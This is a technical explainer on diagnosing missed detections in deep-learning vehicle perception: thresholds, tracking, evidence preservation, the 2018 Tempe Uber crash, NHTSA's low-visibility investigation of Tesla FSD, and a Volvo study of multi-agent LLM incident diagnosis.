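# Diagnosing perception failures in vehicles that use deep learning: lighting, distribution shift and quantization

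## How a vehicle perceives objects, and what counts as a miss

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, use cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect nearby road users. Deep neural networks do much of the processing that identifies objects in the sensor data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted by training on example data. The perception stack is the chain from the sensors through the networks to the list of tracked objects that the driving software acts on. A miss occurs when a relevant object is absent from that list, or appears too late, in the wrong place or under the wrong class.

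Some misses have an obvious cause, such as a failed camera or a crashed program. Others are harder to diagnose because they happen while every part seems to be working. To diagnose those, an engineer has to know what normally happens between light entering the lens and the decision to brake.

### One pedestrian, from light to list

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at dusk, some way ahead of a car with a camera and a lidar. The settings below come from Autoware, an open-source driving system with public documentation.

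Perception starts with the camera. Its lens focuses light onto an image sensor, a Bayer filter covers each pixel with a red, green or blue filter, and an image signal processor corrects the readings and produces the final picture (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). At dusk, a long exposure makes a pedestrian look brighter but adds motion blur, while a short exposure makes the pedestrian look darker and noisier. Either way, some detail is lost before any network runs, and no later stage can recover it.

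The network takes the picture and produces candidate detections, each with a box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Candidates with a score of 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time. The software then discards every candidate whose score is below a fixed score threshold. The default threshold for Autoware's camera detector is 0.35, according to *autoware_tensorrt_yolox*, the detector's manual from TIER IV, one of Autoware's main developers. BEVDet, another camera network in Autoware, keeps candidates with scores of 0.2 or higher.

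A detection's margin is its score minus the threshold. Suppose the pedestrian scores 0.38 against a threshold of 0.35, giving her a margin of 0.03. She is on the list of detected objects, just as she would be with a near-perfect score, because the threshold turns a continuous number into a yes or a no. If slightly different light lowers her score by 0.04 in the next frame, she drops off the list. An engineer who looks only at the boxes would see her disappear, but wouldn't know that her score had changed only slightly and was already close to the threshold.

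Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one person, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It measures the overlap of two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. When two boxes of the same class overlap by more than a set IoU, the software keeps only the higher-scoring one (Tung, Goel and colleagues, *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, 2022). That paper uses the common setting of 0.5, while TIER IV's default is 0.7, which keeps more boxes. If the pedestrian is half-hidden behind a companion, this step can delete a correct box. Some newer detectors skip this step (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, *ALBIREO*, 2026).

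TIER IV warns that some model files include the duplicate-removal step with fixed thresholds, and that the software then ignores the thresholds in the configuration file. An engineer who reads the settings may therefore see a different threshold from the one the car applied.

Sensor fusion then combines the camera's detections with data from the other sensors. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how this works in version 2.0.0. In the camera-lidar configuration, software removes the ground and any points that match a stored map from the lidar point cloud, then groups the remaining points into clusters. A cluster that falls inside a camera box takes that box's class, so a small clump of lidar points can be labelled a pedestrian. A separate network detects objects directly in the lidar data. Filters meant to suppress false alarms include one that keeps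 only objects on the mapped lanes and one that removes clusters caused by raindrops. Any of these filters could in principle remove a real person.

The tracker then links detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. It predicts where each existing track should be, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new ones. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of position and speed whose uncertainty grows with every prediction and shrinks with every matched detection. Autoware's tracker publishes its list of tracks ten times a second by default, even when a detector's result hasn't arrived. An established track can therefore keep the pedestrian on the list through a few missed frames, but the tracker cannot list a pedestrian whom no detector has found yet.

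After a final step predicts each object's path, the object list goes to planning, the software that decides how the car should move. Planning also receives a set of unlabelled obstacle points and a grid that marks blind spots. A pedestrian missing from the object list may still appear among the obstacle points, so whether the car perceived her can depend on which output you check.

All this assumes a stack with separate stages. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such modular systems with end-to-end ones, which consist entirely of learned models. In the extreme case, an end-to-end system may turn images into a driving decision without producing any boxes, scores or tracks to inspect, and debugging becomes general neural-network analysis. TIER IV's published reference model, METEOR, is an intermediate design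 that uses one network of 54 million parameters to produce the outputs for twelve driving tasks. The outputs of such a network remain separate, but a disturbance in the layers they share can affect several at once.

### The forms of a miss

A miss means that the perception stack never detected an object, detected it late, lost it after detecting it, gave it the wrong class, or put it in the wrong position.

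The form of a miss narrows the search for its cause. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which proposes testing vehicles by deliberately inserting perception errors, links missed detections to poor generalization by the network, degraded input or bad synchronization between components. For late recognition, it lists overloaded processors, memory bottlenecks and delays in sensor data. An engineer who mistakes a late detection for a failure to recognise a pedestrian could spend weeks on the training data when the graphics processor was overloaded. The engineer could also wrongly blame the hardware, since a network may detect a distant pedestrian late because she is only a few pixels tall. If a pedestrian was on the list of detected objects and then dropped off it, the network can recognise that person in that street, so the engineer can look instead at what changed between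 the frames, or at the tracker.

The best-known example of a wrong-class miss is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's own data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was a little over 100 metres away. The system classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, and it switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her tracking history, and without it the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class held for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place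 her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

So the sensors had found her, early and repeatedly. Anyone who asked only whether the system detected the pedestrian would have answered yes and closed the file. The fault lay in the combination of an unstable class with a rule about tracking history, and Uber later changed the software so that the history survives a change of class. (The NTSB also examined the inattentive operator, the limits on emergency braking and the company's safety culture; perception was one part of a longer story.)

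Errors in an object's position or speed count as misses. If the stack reports a pedestrian as farther away than she is, the car may keep driving as though the road were clear. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates how often perception errors lead to collisions, groups these errors with outright misses because they affect safety similarly.

Whether a failure to report an object counts as a miss also depends on its relevance to safety. Every detector fails to report somebody at the far end of a long street, and most of those failures are harmless. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, defines patterns such as "objects missed within 20 metres of the vehicle" and counts only the hazardous ones. Distance alone is a crude test, though, since the perception problems in the Tempe crash began at about 100 metres.

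### Recall, precision and mAP

Engineers judge a detector by comparing its output with the real objects that people have marked in the same images. A detection usually counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its box overlaps the marked one by some minimum IoU, often 0.5. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the number of real objects (true positives plus false negatives). Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of detections (true positives plus false positives).

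Lowering the score threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, because the detector keeps more correct detections but also more false ones. The average precision for a class is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall across all thresholds. The mean over all classes, called mAP, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the usual summary score for a detector.

mAP has two weaknesses for diagnosing a single miss. First, it summarises performance over all thresholds, but the car uses only one, so two networks with equal mAP can behave quite differently at a threshold of 0.35. Second, it averages over objects. If a detector finds 960 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test, its recall is 0.96 whether the 40 misses are scattered at random or are all people in dark coats on wet nights. To tell these cases apart, an engineer has to compute recall on a slice, a subset of the data defined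 by a shared condition.

### Why nothing needs to be broken

Shaw and colleagues describe conventional debugging as a process in which engineers locate the faulty place in the program, explain how it produces the failure, and repair it. When a trained network misses a pedestrian, there may be no such place. The code that multiplies the image values by the weights can do exactly what its programmers intended, and the weights come from training, so no one wrote a line that excludes the pedestrian.

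A miss also doesn't have to violate a specification. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "100% accuracy" among its non-goals, and any realistic requirement for a detector is statistical. If the example above required a recall of 0.95, the network with a recall of 0.96 would pass despite missing 40 pedestrians. The camera can be within its tolerances and the tracker can work as designed when a miss occurs. In Tempe, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures.

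A learned detector can miss an object in one video frame and find it in the next, even when the two frames look the same to a person. Tung and colleagues measured this on street videos whose frames could be as little as 0.03 seconds apart. They defined consistency as the share of objects present in two neighbouring frames that a detector either found in both or missed in both. Across four well-known detectors, consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. At the low end, the detector found about one in six of these objects in only one of the two frames. These were general-purpose detectors with a strict threshold of 0.7, so the percentages don't carry over to a production car.

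Newer networks still show this effect. Taherin and colleagues call it detector flicker and found it often in dashcam footage. They added a rule that reports a confirmed object's predicted box during brief gaps in detection. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was between 0.572 and 0.578 in versions of their system without the rule, and 0.617 with it.

If a network misses a person with a bicycle but detected the same person and bicycle a thirtieth of a second earlier, a thin margin and a small disturbance would explain this flicker better than an inability to recognise people with bicycles. Investigators still need to rule out ordinary bugs. For instance, one of the camera-lidar networks available in Autoware keeps using the last image from each camera even when that image is old, and a miss on an old image can look just like a failure of recognition.

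### Three suspects

When no component is plainly broken, three causes deserve a test.

Nuisance variation is a change in the input that should not change the right answer, such as lower light, glare, or a shift of the image by a few pixels. For example, a network should still recognize a pedestrian under a sodium lamp. Training encourages this consistency but does not guarantee it, so the score the network gives the pedestrian may change with the lighting.

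Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use, such as images from a new city or camera, or of a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the training set was assembled. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) name it as a reason networks misclassify objects, and add that faults early in a perception pipeline propagate through the later stages. Distribution shift can overlap with nuisance variation, since a dark street may be both a change of lighting and a kind of scene that was rare in the training data.

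Quantization means storing and computing a network's numbers at lower precision, for example as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating point (FP32). Developers use it to make networks fast enough for the computer in the car. Apollo, another open driving platform, adopted INT8 in version 2.5 to run its camera network in real time. Rounding changes the scores slightly, which matters most for objects whose margin was already small. The network in the car may therefore differ from the one that engineers evaluated at full precision.

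To investigate a miss, engineers first preserve the record, because logs get overwritten and software gets updated, and state exactly which object was missed, when and in what form. They then find the stage at which the object was lost and try to reproduce the loss from the recorded data. Once they can reproduce it, they test whether lighting or other nuisance variation, distribution shift or quantization contributed, and if more than one did, they work out how much each contributed. Finally, they choose a fix and check that it works and has not produced new misses elsewhere.

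## Securing the record and stating what failed

Evidence starts to disappear soon after a miss, and the first explanation people give one another tends to persist. On the first day, engineers should therefore copy everything they may need, identify when perception went wrong, and write down what failed without saying why.

### What to save

Investigators should first save the sensor data in the rawest form the car kept. Video meant for human viewers has usually been compressed, so it can differ slightly from the image the network received, and that can change the result for an object the network only narrowly detected or missed. The record should also include each frame's exposure time and gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal), because without them nobody can later tell a dark street from a short exposure. Investigators should photograph the lens and windscreen before anyone touches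 them, since a smear can cause glare that a later test with a clean camera won't show.

A software version number does not identify the network well enough. Engineers train a network, export it to a model file, and compile that file into an engine, the program that runs on the car's processor. Compilation can change the numerical precision and merge operations, so two cars with the same trained weights may compute slightly different scores. The team should save the engine itself, along with the model file, the processor's driver software, the camera calibration and all settings. The settings alone can mislead because some thresholds, such as TIER IV's, are built in.

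An update can remove the failed network from the car overnight. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reported that Tesla began rolling out version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system, in November 2026. Tesla says this version has an upgraded vision encoder, the part of the network that first processes the images. A car that crashed on version 14 and then installs version 15 no longer contains the network under investigation.

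The final object list shows that a pedestrian was missed, but not which stage dropped her. To find that stage, engineers need the intermediate outputs: every candidate detection with its score (including those below the threshold), the boxes before and after duplicate removal, the lidar clusters, and the objects that each filter rejected. They also need the tracker's state, which includes each track's identity, class history, speed and uncertainty. In the Tempe crash, a log of final positions alone would not have shown that the system discarded tracking history.

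Timing data should include when each sensor captured its data, when the data reached each processing stage, how long each stage took, and how heavily loaded the processors were. This data is needed because a camera image can look sharp even when it is half a second old.

Few cars store all of this, and the gaps limit what engineers can later reproduce by log replay (running the recorded sensor data through the software again). It helps to write down what the car didn't record. Otherwise, an engineer who later finds an empty field for low-scoring candidates can't tell whether the detector produced none or the logger didn't save them.

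### The last normal moment and the first abnormal one

People who report a failure often get the time wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless haulage trucks. Staff there often write a trouble ticket in the field after the truck has stopped, so its timestamp can be several minutes after the fault began, but automated log analysis needs a window of a few seconds.

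Their procedure starts from the ticket's time and searches the logs for two anchors, the last moment the system operated normally and the moment of the first error. It converts both times to UTC and records the status of every subsystem at each anchor. Software then builds an event chain, a timeline of the important log messages, state changes and unusual signals between the anchors.

For a perception miss, the anchors depend on which output you look at. In an example with invented numbers, a ticket puts a dusk near-collision with a pedestrian at 18:45, but the log shows hard braking at 18:42:09.8. The detector's score for the pedestrian fell from 0.38 at 18:42:07.0 to 0.33 at 18:42:07.1, below the threshold of 0.35. The tracker kept her on the object list by prediction until 18:42:07.5, and she was gone at 18:42:07.6. The first abnormal moment is therefore 18:42:07.1 for the detector and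 18:42:07.6 for the object list. An engineer who looked for a change in the image only around 18:42:07.6 would look half a second too late.

The system could fail to detect this pedestrian without producing an error message, so "normal" has to mean that the system missed nothing, whatever the error log contains.

If the car never detected the object, there is no last normal moment, so the timeline has to start at the first frame in which the detector should have found it. Someone who already knows where a pedestrian was will spot her too early, so the team needs a rule it can apply without hindsight, such as the pixel height at which this detector usually finds pedestrians in clear daylight.

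### A symptom statement without a theory

Once the team has established the times, it can write down the symptom. For the invented case, a usable statement is: "From 18:42:07.6 until braking began at 18:42:09.8, the object list contained no pedestrian at the position where one is visible in the front camera's images. The list had contained her until 18:42:07.5." A bad statement is: "The low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost the pedestrian." This may turn out to be true, but it will lead everyone who reads it to investigate the sun first.

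Seegers and colleagues built this separation into an automated workflow in which several agents, each a separate session of a large language model, analyse an incident in parallel using different methods. The workflow first rewrites the ticket in neutral terms. If the reporter suggested a cause, only one agent sees it, and that agent must look for evidence both for and against it. In support of this design, Seegers and colleagues cite an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs in which agents that had formed an early theory, or taken one from the prompt, rarely abandoned it, even when later evidence contradicted it. People anchor on early theories too, so the same separation makes sense in a human team.

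In one of their cases, a truck failed to perceive terrain. Under a reduced speed limit, it stopped at a ramp edge that represented a forbidden drop-off, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a gap between the switch-on and switch-off values that stops a system from toggling. The missing hysteresis was in the software's search for non-drivable terrain, which ran only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched the search off and hid the edge. A single agent that had read the whole ticket repeated the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. In the workflow, an agent that had never seen the theory connected the overspeed to the suspended search. It could do so only because the neutral rewrite kept the overspeed as a fact and removed the claim about what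 it had caused.

Discarding the reporter's theory would also have been a mistake. In another case, only the agent assigned to test the theory produced an explanation that both of the study's human experts gave full marks. In a third case, the reporter wrongly suspected the place where the truck unloaded, and the agent trying to refute this found the real defect, a safety check that reset after a remote restart and briefly reported a safe angle.

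The researchers compared the workflow with the single agent on 12 past incidents that they had not used for tuning, using the code as it stood just before each fix. Both configurations used the same model and tools and could offer three explanations. In 10 cases, the workflow's explanations named a file that the engineers later changed, compared with 8 for the single agent. The workflow did better in four cases, worse in two and equally well in six. Its median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. This is weak evidence for the workflow as a whole, and the researchers acknowledge that a gap of two cases may be chance variation between runs. The evidence for hiding the theory is weaker still, because the two configurations differed in several other ways and only the ramp case clearly shows a bad suggestion misleading the single agent. But a human team can easily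 take the same precaution by giving the reporter's theory to one engineer to test and the neutral statement to the others.

Investigators can mistake a theory for an observation. For example, "the camera was dazzled" is a conclusion. The observation behind it might be that 30% of the pixels around the pedestrian were at their maximum value (an invented figure), which the sun, an exposure setting or a dirty windscreen could have caused.

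### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

An investigation of Tesla's FSD shows how hard these steps become when the investigator does not own the records. FSD relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. NHTSA began with the broad question of how well FSD could detect and respond to reduced visibility.

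When the agency closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The new stage covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) has narrowed its focus to degradation detection, the software meant to detect when a camera's view is too poor to rely on and warn the driver in time.

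NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it.

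These crashes therefore involved two failures. The car missed a vehicle, and it also failed to recognise soon enough that it was likely to miss vehicles. A better warning might save the driver, but it would not fix the first failure. The summary also groups "lost track of" with "never detected". These are different kinds of miss, and each crash needs its own timeline to show which one occurred.

The full count is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD active, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that the agency is examining whether six further crashes are related. Because the count is uncertain, nobody can calculate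 a reliable crash rate for these conditions or tell whether the rate fell after an update.

A company that looks only for crashes in which the car itself logged poor visibility will miss those in which the car failed to detect it. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash avoids this by including reduced visibility that the car detected, that someone identified afterwards, or that a customer alleged. The definition also covers any crash in which FSD was active during the last 15 seconds, so a crash still counts if the system hands over control just before impact.

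A separate NHTSA investigation, into traffic violations by cars using FSD, shows how poor labels slow the review of records. Electrek (2026) reported that the agency asked for a timeline of each incident starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla replied that keyword searches returned many unrelated records, so people had to read them one by one. Asianet Newsable reported that 8,313 records remained and that Tesla could process about 300 a day, or roughly 28 days of reading. Labeling incidents as they came in would have saved much of that time.

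### A regulator's checklist

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for evidence. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is useful well beyond this case because it sets out what an outside investigator needs to judge a perception failure. The main technical items are listed below.

| Evidence | What NHTSA requested | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | FSD version and firmware at the time of each crash, and whether the car had two named updates | Which software was running |
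| Logs | Event data recorder files, messages between the car's control units, and other data on control and object detection | What the car and driver did, and when |
| Video | Recordings with and without annotations, a recreation of the driver's display, and drawings of the planned path | Whether an object was visible, and whether the software had it |
| Timing | Intervals between the first sight of an obscurity, its recognition, the decision to stay engaged or disengage, the alert, and disengagement | Where the time went |
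| Error counts | True and false positives and negatives for two versions of the visibility check, with their thresholds | How the check trades missed conditions against false alarms |
| Training data | Dataset sizes, and the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust | Whether developers had covered the condition |
| Operating range | Maximum detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the object lay within the system's expected reach |

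Annotated video shows which objects the software found, but a viewer who sees boxes on some cars will pay less attention to the rest. With plain video, a viewer can mark the visible objects first and then compare them with the software's output.

The intervals matter because a late warning can have different causes. Suppose a dust cloud comes into view of two cars five seconds before each crashes, and both drivers get an alert 0.8 seconds before impact. In the first car, the software takes 4.0 seconds to recognise the dust and another 0.2 seconds to issue the alert. In the second, it recognises the dust after 0.5 seconds but waits 3.7 seconds to issue the alert. The first car has a problem with recognition, and the second has a problem with the rule that decides when to warn.

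NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and about any rise in missed conditions that came with them. A single summary figure can hide this tradeoff. In an invented test with 1,000 obscured scenes and 10,000 clear ones, the check misses 50 obscured scenes and raises 300 false alarms before a change. After the change, it misses 120 obscured scenes and raises 100 false alarms. Accuracy, the share of scenes it judges correctly, rises from 96.8% to 98.0%, even though missed obscured scenes more than double.

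An alert in the log does not prove that the driver noticed it. The letter refers to a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks Tesla to separate visual alerts, alerts with sound, and alerts that drivers never see.

Tesla must also supply each document's creation date, authors, modification history and version tags. An internal team should keep the same details for its own evidence, or it may be unable to show later that a log is the original. The team should also keep raw sensor frames, exposure settings and the compiled engine. NHTSA's letter does not name these in its list for each crash, although a catch-all clause for other relevant data might cover some of them.

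### Tesla's position, and what followed

Tesla argues publicly that cameras are sufficient and have improved. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk as saying that Tesla switched radar off because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which vehicles, and in the July letter the agency asks for a technical description, the test results, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. Even if the claim about glare is right, it would not address the crashes in fog and dust, where particles in the air block or scatter light before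 it reaches the lens.

A different update concerns the warning itself. Tesla began developing changes to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, this update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This could mean that the driver would have been warned earlier, but not necessarily that any of the three crashes would have been avoided. Tesla did not suggest in its analysis that the update may have affected the other six.

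Outsiders cannot check the analysis. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its first response, and *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. The July 2026 letter names one internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the title is an engineering finding, an argument or a joke.

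Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for evidence on individual crashes, the photon-counting tests and the "Radar Saves Us" material. No later public filing shows what Tesla submitted.

News since then has not filled the gap. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed stretch of freeway in California, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed his account or established that poor visibility played a part. The car's logs could show what the system was doing. In November Tesla claimed that version 15 of FSD handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but that figure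 covers such cases in general and does not measure misses in glare, fog or dust.

### How far to trust a named cause

Even with a complete record, competent people may disagree about whether an explanation is right. In the Volvo study, two engineers from the driving-software team independently scored the workflow's top three explanations for each of the 12 incidents on a scale of 1 to 5. Both could see the actual fix. A score of 4 meant that the explanation identified the right defect, even if it got part of the mechanism wrong. One engineer gave at least one explanation a 4 or better in 9 incidents, and the other did so in only 4 incidents.

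The second engineer was stricter throughout and accepted nothing that the first had rejected. The two gave identical scores to 31% of the explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.33. The study would have reported a success rate of 75% with only the first engineer or 33% with only the second, and readers could not have seen the disagreement.

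In three cases the workflow named a file or module that the real fix had changed, but both engineers rejected its explanation of what had gone wrong there. Perception failures are likely to be even harder to diagnose, because there may be no faulty file to find and the investigator has no known fix to compare an explanation with.

A claimed root cause is therefore a judgement, and a report should record who made it and how much it covers. "The camera detector lost her" is a weaker claim than "the detector lost her because the exposure was too short", and the evidence may support only the weaker one. The Volvo engineers agreed more often at that coarser level. In 8 of the 12 cases, both accepted that an explanation had at least identified the right subsystem or a real contributing factor. It makes sense to have two people score an explanation separately before they discuss it, to report both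 scores, and to treat the cause as unproven until someone changes the suspected factor and the miss goes away.

The timeline proved more reliable than the explanations. Neither engineer found any event chain misleading, and in 8 cases both said the chain at least narrowed the search to the right area. But the software that builds the timeline picks out unusual values, so it can leave out a cause that stays within the normal range. This matters for perception because a drop in a confidence score from 0.38 to 0.33 is within that range, so engineers have to add it to the timeline themselves.

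Tesla's figure of three crashes in nine is also the company's judgement of its own update. To find out how much the figure depends on who judged the crashes, a second team would need to assess the same nine from the same records without seeing Tesla's verdicts.

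## Finding where in the system the object was lost

Once engineers have saved the record and stated the symptom, they follow the object through the recorded outputs of the perception stack to find the stage at which it disappeared. To test a suspect stage, they replace its output with a correct one, rerun the later stages and see whether the miss goes away.

### Following the object through the stages

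Searching the logs by position and time is safer than searching by label, because a search for "pedestrian" will miss a person whom the software listed as a vehicle. The engineer can work out where the person was at each moment, convert that position into each sensor's coordinates, and look at everything each stage produced there.

The engineer starts with the raw sensor data. For lidar, the engineer counts the points returned from the pedestrian's position and compares that with the count from the same spot when it was empty. A camera can record differences in dark areas that an ordinary screen doesn't show, so the engineer should brighten the raw image before deciding that the pedestrian isn't in it. If no sensor recorded the pedestrian, the engineer next checks the lens, the exposure, the sensors' range and whether anything blocked their view.

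The next thing to check is the processed image, the exact array of numbers that entered the network. Software often crops and shrinks the camera's image to produce it. A hypothetical pedestrian 48 pixels tall in the original would be only 16 pixels tall after the image was shrunk to a third of its height, and a person watching the full-size video would not see that change. The crop may also have cut the pedestrian off, or the array may come from an old frame.

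The engineer then looks at the candidate detections with the score threshold set close to zero. In the invented dusk case from the previous section, this reveals a pedestrian box with a score of 0.33, just under the threshold of 0.35. A high-scoring box with the wrong class would indicate a different problem, and the absence of any box would indicate a third. With almost no threshold, though, a detector produces boxes nearly everywhere, so a pedestrian score of 0.04 means very little if the same spot scores 0.03 in other frames where the road is empty. The engineer should also compare the boxes before and after duplicate removal, in case the pedestrian's box was discarded because it overlapped a neighbour's.

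After that, camera and lidar data pass through separate branches until fusion, so the engineer has to check each branch separately for where the pedestrian was lost. Suppose the camera loses her but the lidar still returns a cluster of points from her. In a stack like Autoware's, a cluster takes its class from the camera box it falls inside, so this cluster gets no class from the camera. The engineer checks whether the cluster survived, whether the separate lidar network found her, and whether any filter rejected her.

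The last place to check is the track list. The tracker may have received a detection but not matched it to her track, or it may have needed more detections before starting a new track. In the invented case, it deleted her track after half a second without a match.

Shaw and colleagues distinguish between tracing a failure to a module, to a particular message a module sent, and to a piece of code. The search described here usually traces the failure to a message, such as the detector's output at 18:42:07.1.

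### Replacing one stage's output

The stage where the pedestrian disappeared may not be the stage at fault. The detector may have lost her because it received a bad image, and a tracker that kept objects for longer without new detections might have kept her anyway. To help find the fault, the engineer can run a substitution test, which replaces one stage's output with the correct output and leaves the earlier stages unchanged. The engineer then reruns every later stage on the recording and checks whether the pedestrian appears in the object list.

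For the detector, the correct output is a hand-drawn box around the pedestrian with the right class and a realistic score, such as one the detector gives to similar pedestrians in good light. A score of 1.0 could hide a weakness in a later stage.

Replacing the final object list with a correct one always removes the miss, so its success doesn't help locate the fault. Late substitutions usually work for much the same reason. The engineer learns more by finding where one substitution fails and the next succeeds. Suppose a pedestrian is still missing when the engineer supplies a clear, well-exposed image, but she appears on the list when the engineer supplies the correct box. Then the detector fails even with good input, and the stages after it work when the detection is right.

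That reasoning depends on having a correct output to supply, which is easy for boxes but hard for images, because there is no single correct picture of a street at dusk. If the detector finds the pedestrian once the image is brightened, the exposure may have been at fault, or the detector may be too weak to handle ordinary dusk.

Several nontrivial substitutions can each remove the failure. In a system with camera and lidar branches, substituting a correct camera box or a correct lidar detection may be enough to keep the system from losing the pedestrian. Giving the tracker a longer memory could also be enough. Each result shows that a change would have been sufficient, but not that the stage broke any requirement or is the best one to repair.

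Sometimes no single substitution recovers the object. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, and a map filter would have rejected her anyway because the map puts her outside the lane. Correcting only the detector fails because the filter then removes her, and disabling only the filter fails because there is no detection to pass on. An engineer who tries one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither component is at fault. The problem shows up only when both changes are made together, and dividing responsibility between the two causes takes a separate set of tests.

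Later stages can also compensate for earlier errors. A tracker that predicts through short gaps will hide the misses of a detector that loses the pedestrian in every third frame, so a correct object list doesn't prove that the detector is working properly. A tracker may also perform worse when given perfectly steady hand-drawn boxes, because developers tune it to the noisy boxes it normally receives.

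The most serious difficulty is that a changed output affects everything after it. Shaw and colleagues point out that a driving system calls its modules hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that their outputs keep influencing what the sensors receive next. If the corrected detection makes the car brake, the recorded images soon stop matching the car's position. A test on recorded data can therefore show whether the pedestrian returns to the object list, but engineers need a simulator to learn whether the car would have stopped. Both answers depend on how faithfully the rerun reproduces the original drive.

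### What an end-to-end network leaves to inspect

When an end-to-end network produces no boxes to check or replace, engineers can still inspect its input and output. They can also cover the pedestrian in the image, or paste her in elsewhere, and see whether the steering or braking command changes. Shaw and colleagues describe a more systematic method, Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), which assigns each input feature a value for its contribution to the model's output. If the pedestrian's pixels contribute almost nothing to the braking command, the network effectively ignored her, although SHAP doesn't show why.

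Engineers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe succeeds at an early layer but fails at a later one, the information was probably lost between them. Even where the probe succeeds, the network may not have used the information.

Engineers can do part of the stage-by-stage search on networks with a separate output for each task, such as TIER IV's METEOR. The substitution test is less useful on these networks because replacing the object output has no effect unless a later stage uses it.

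### The Tempe crash, stage by stage

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe is the best public example of such a search. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar supplied the first classification, and lidar supplied all the later ones. The software classified unknown objects as "Other".

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
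|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her on the right |
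| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

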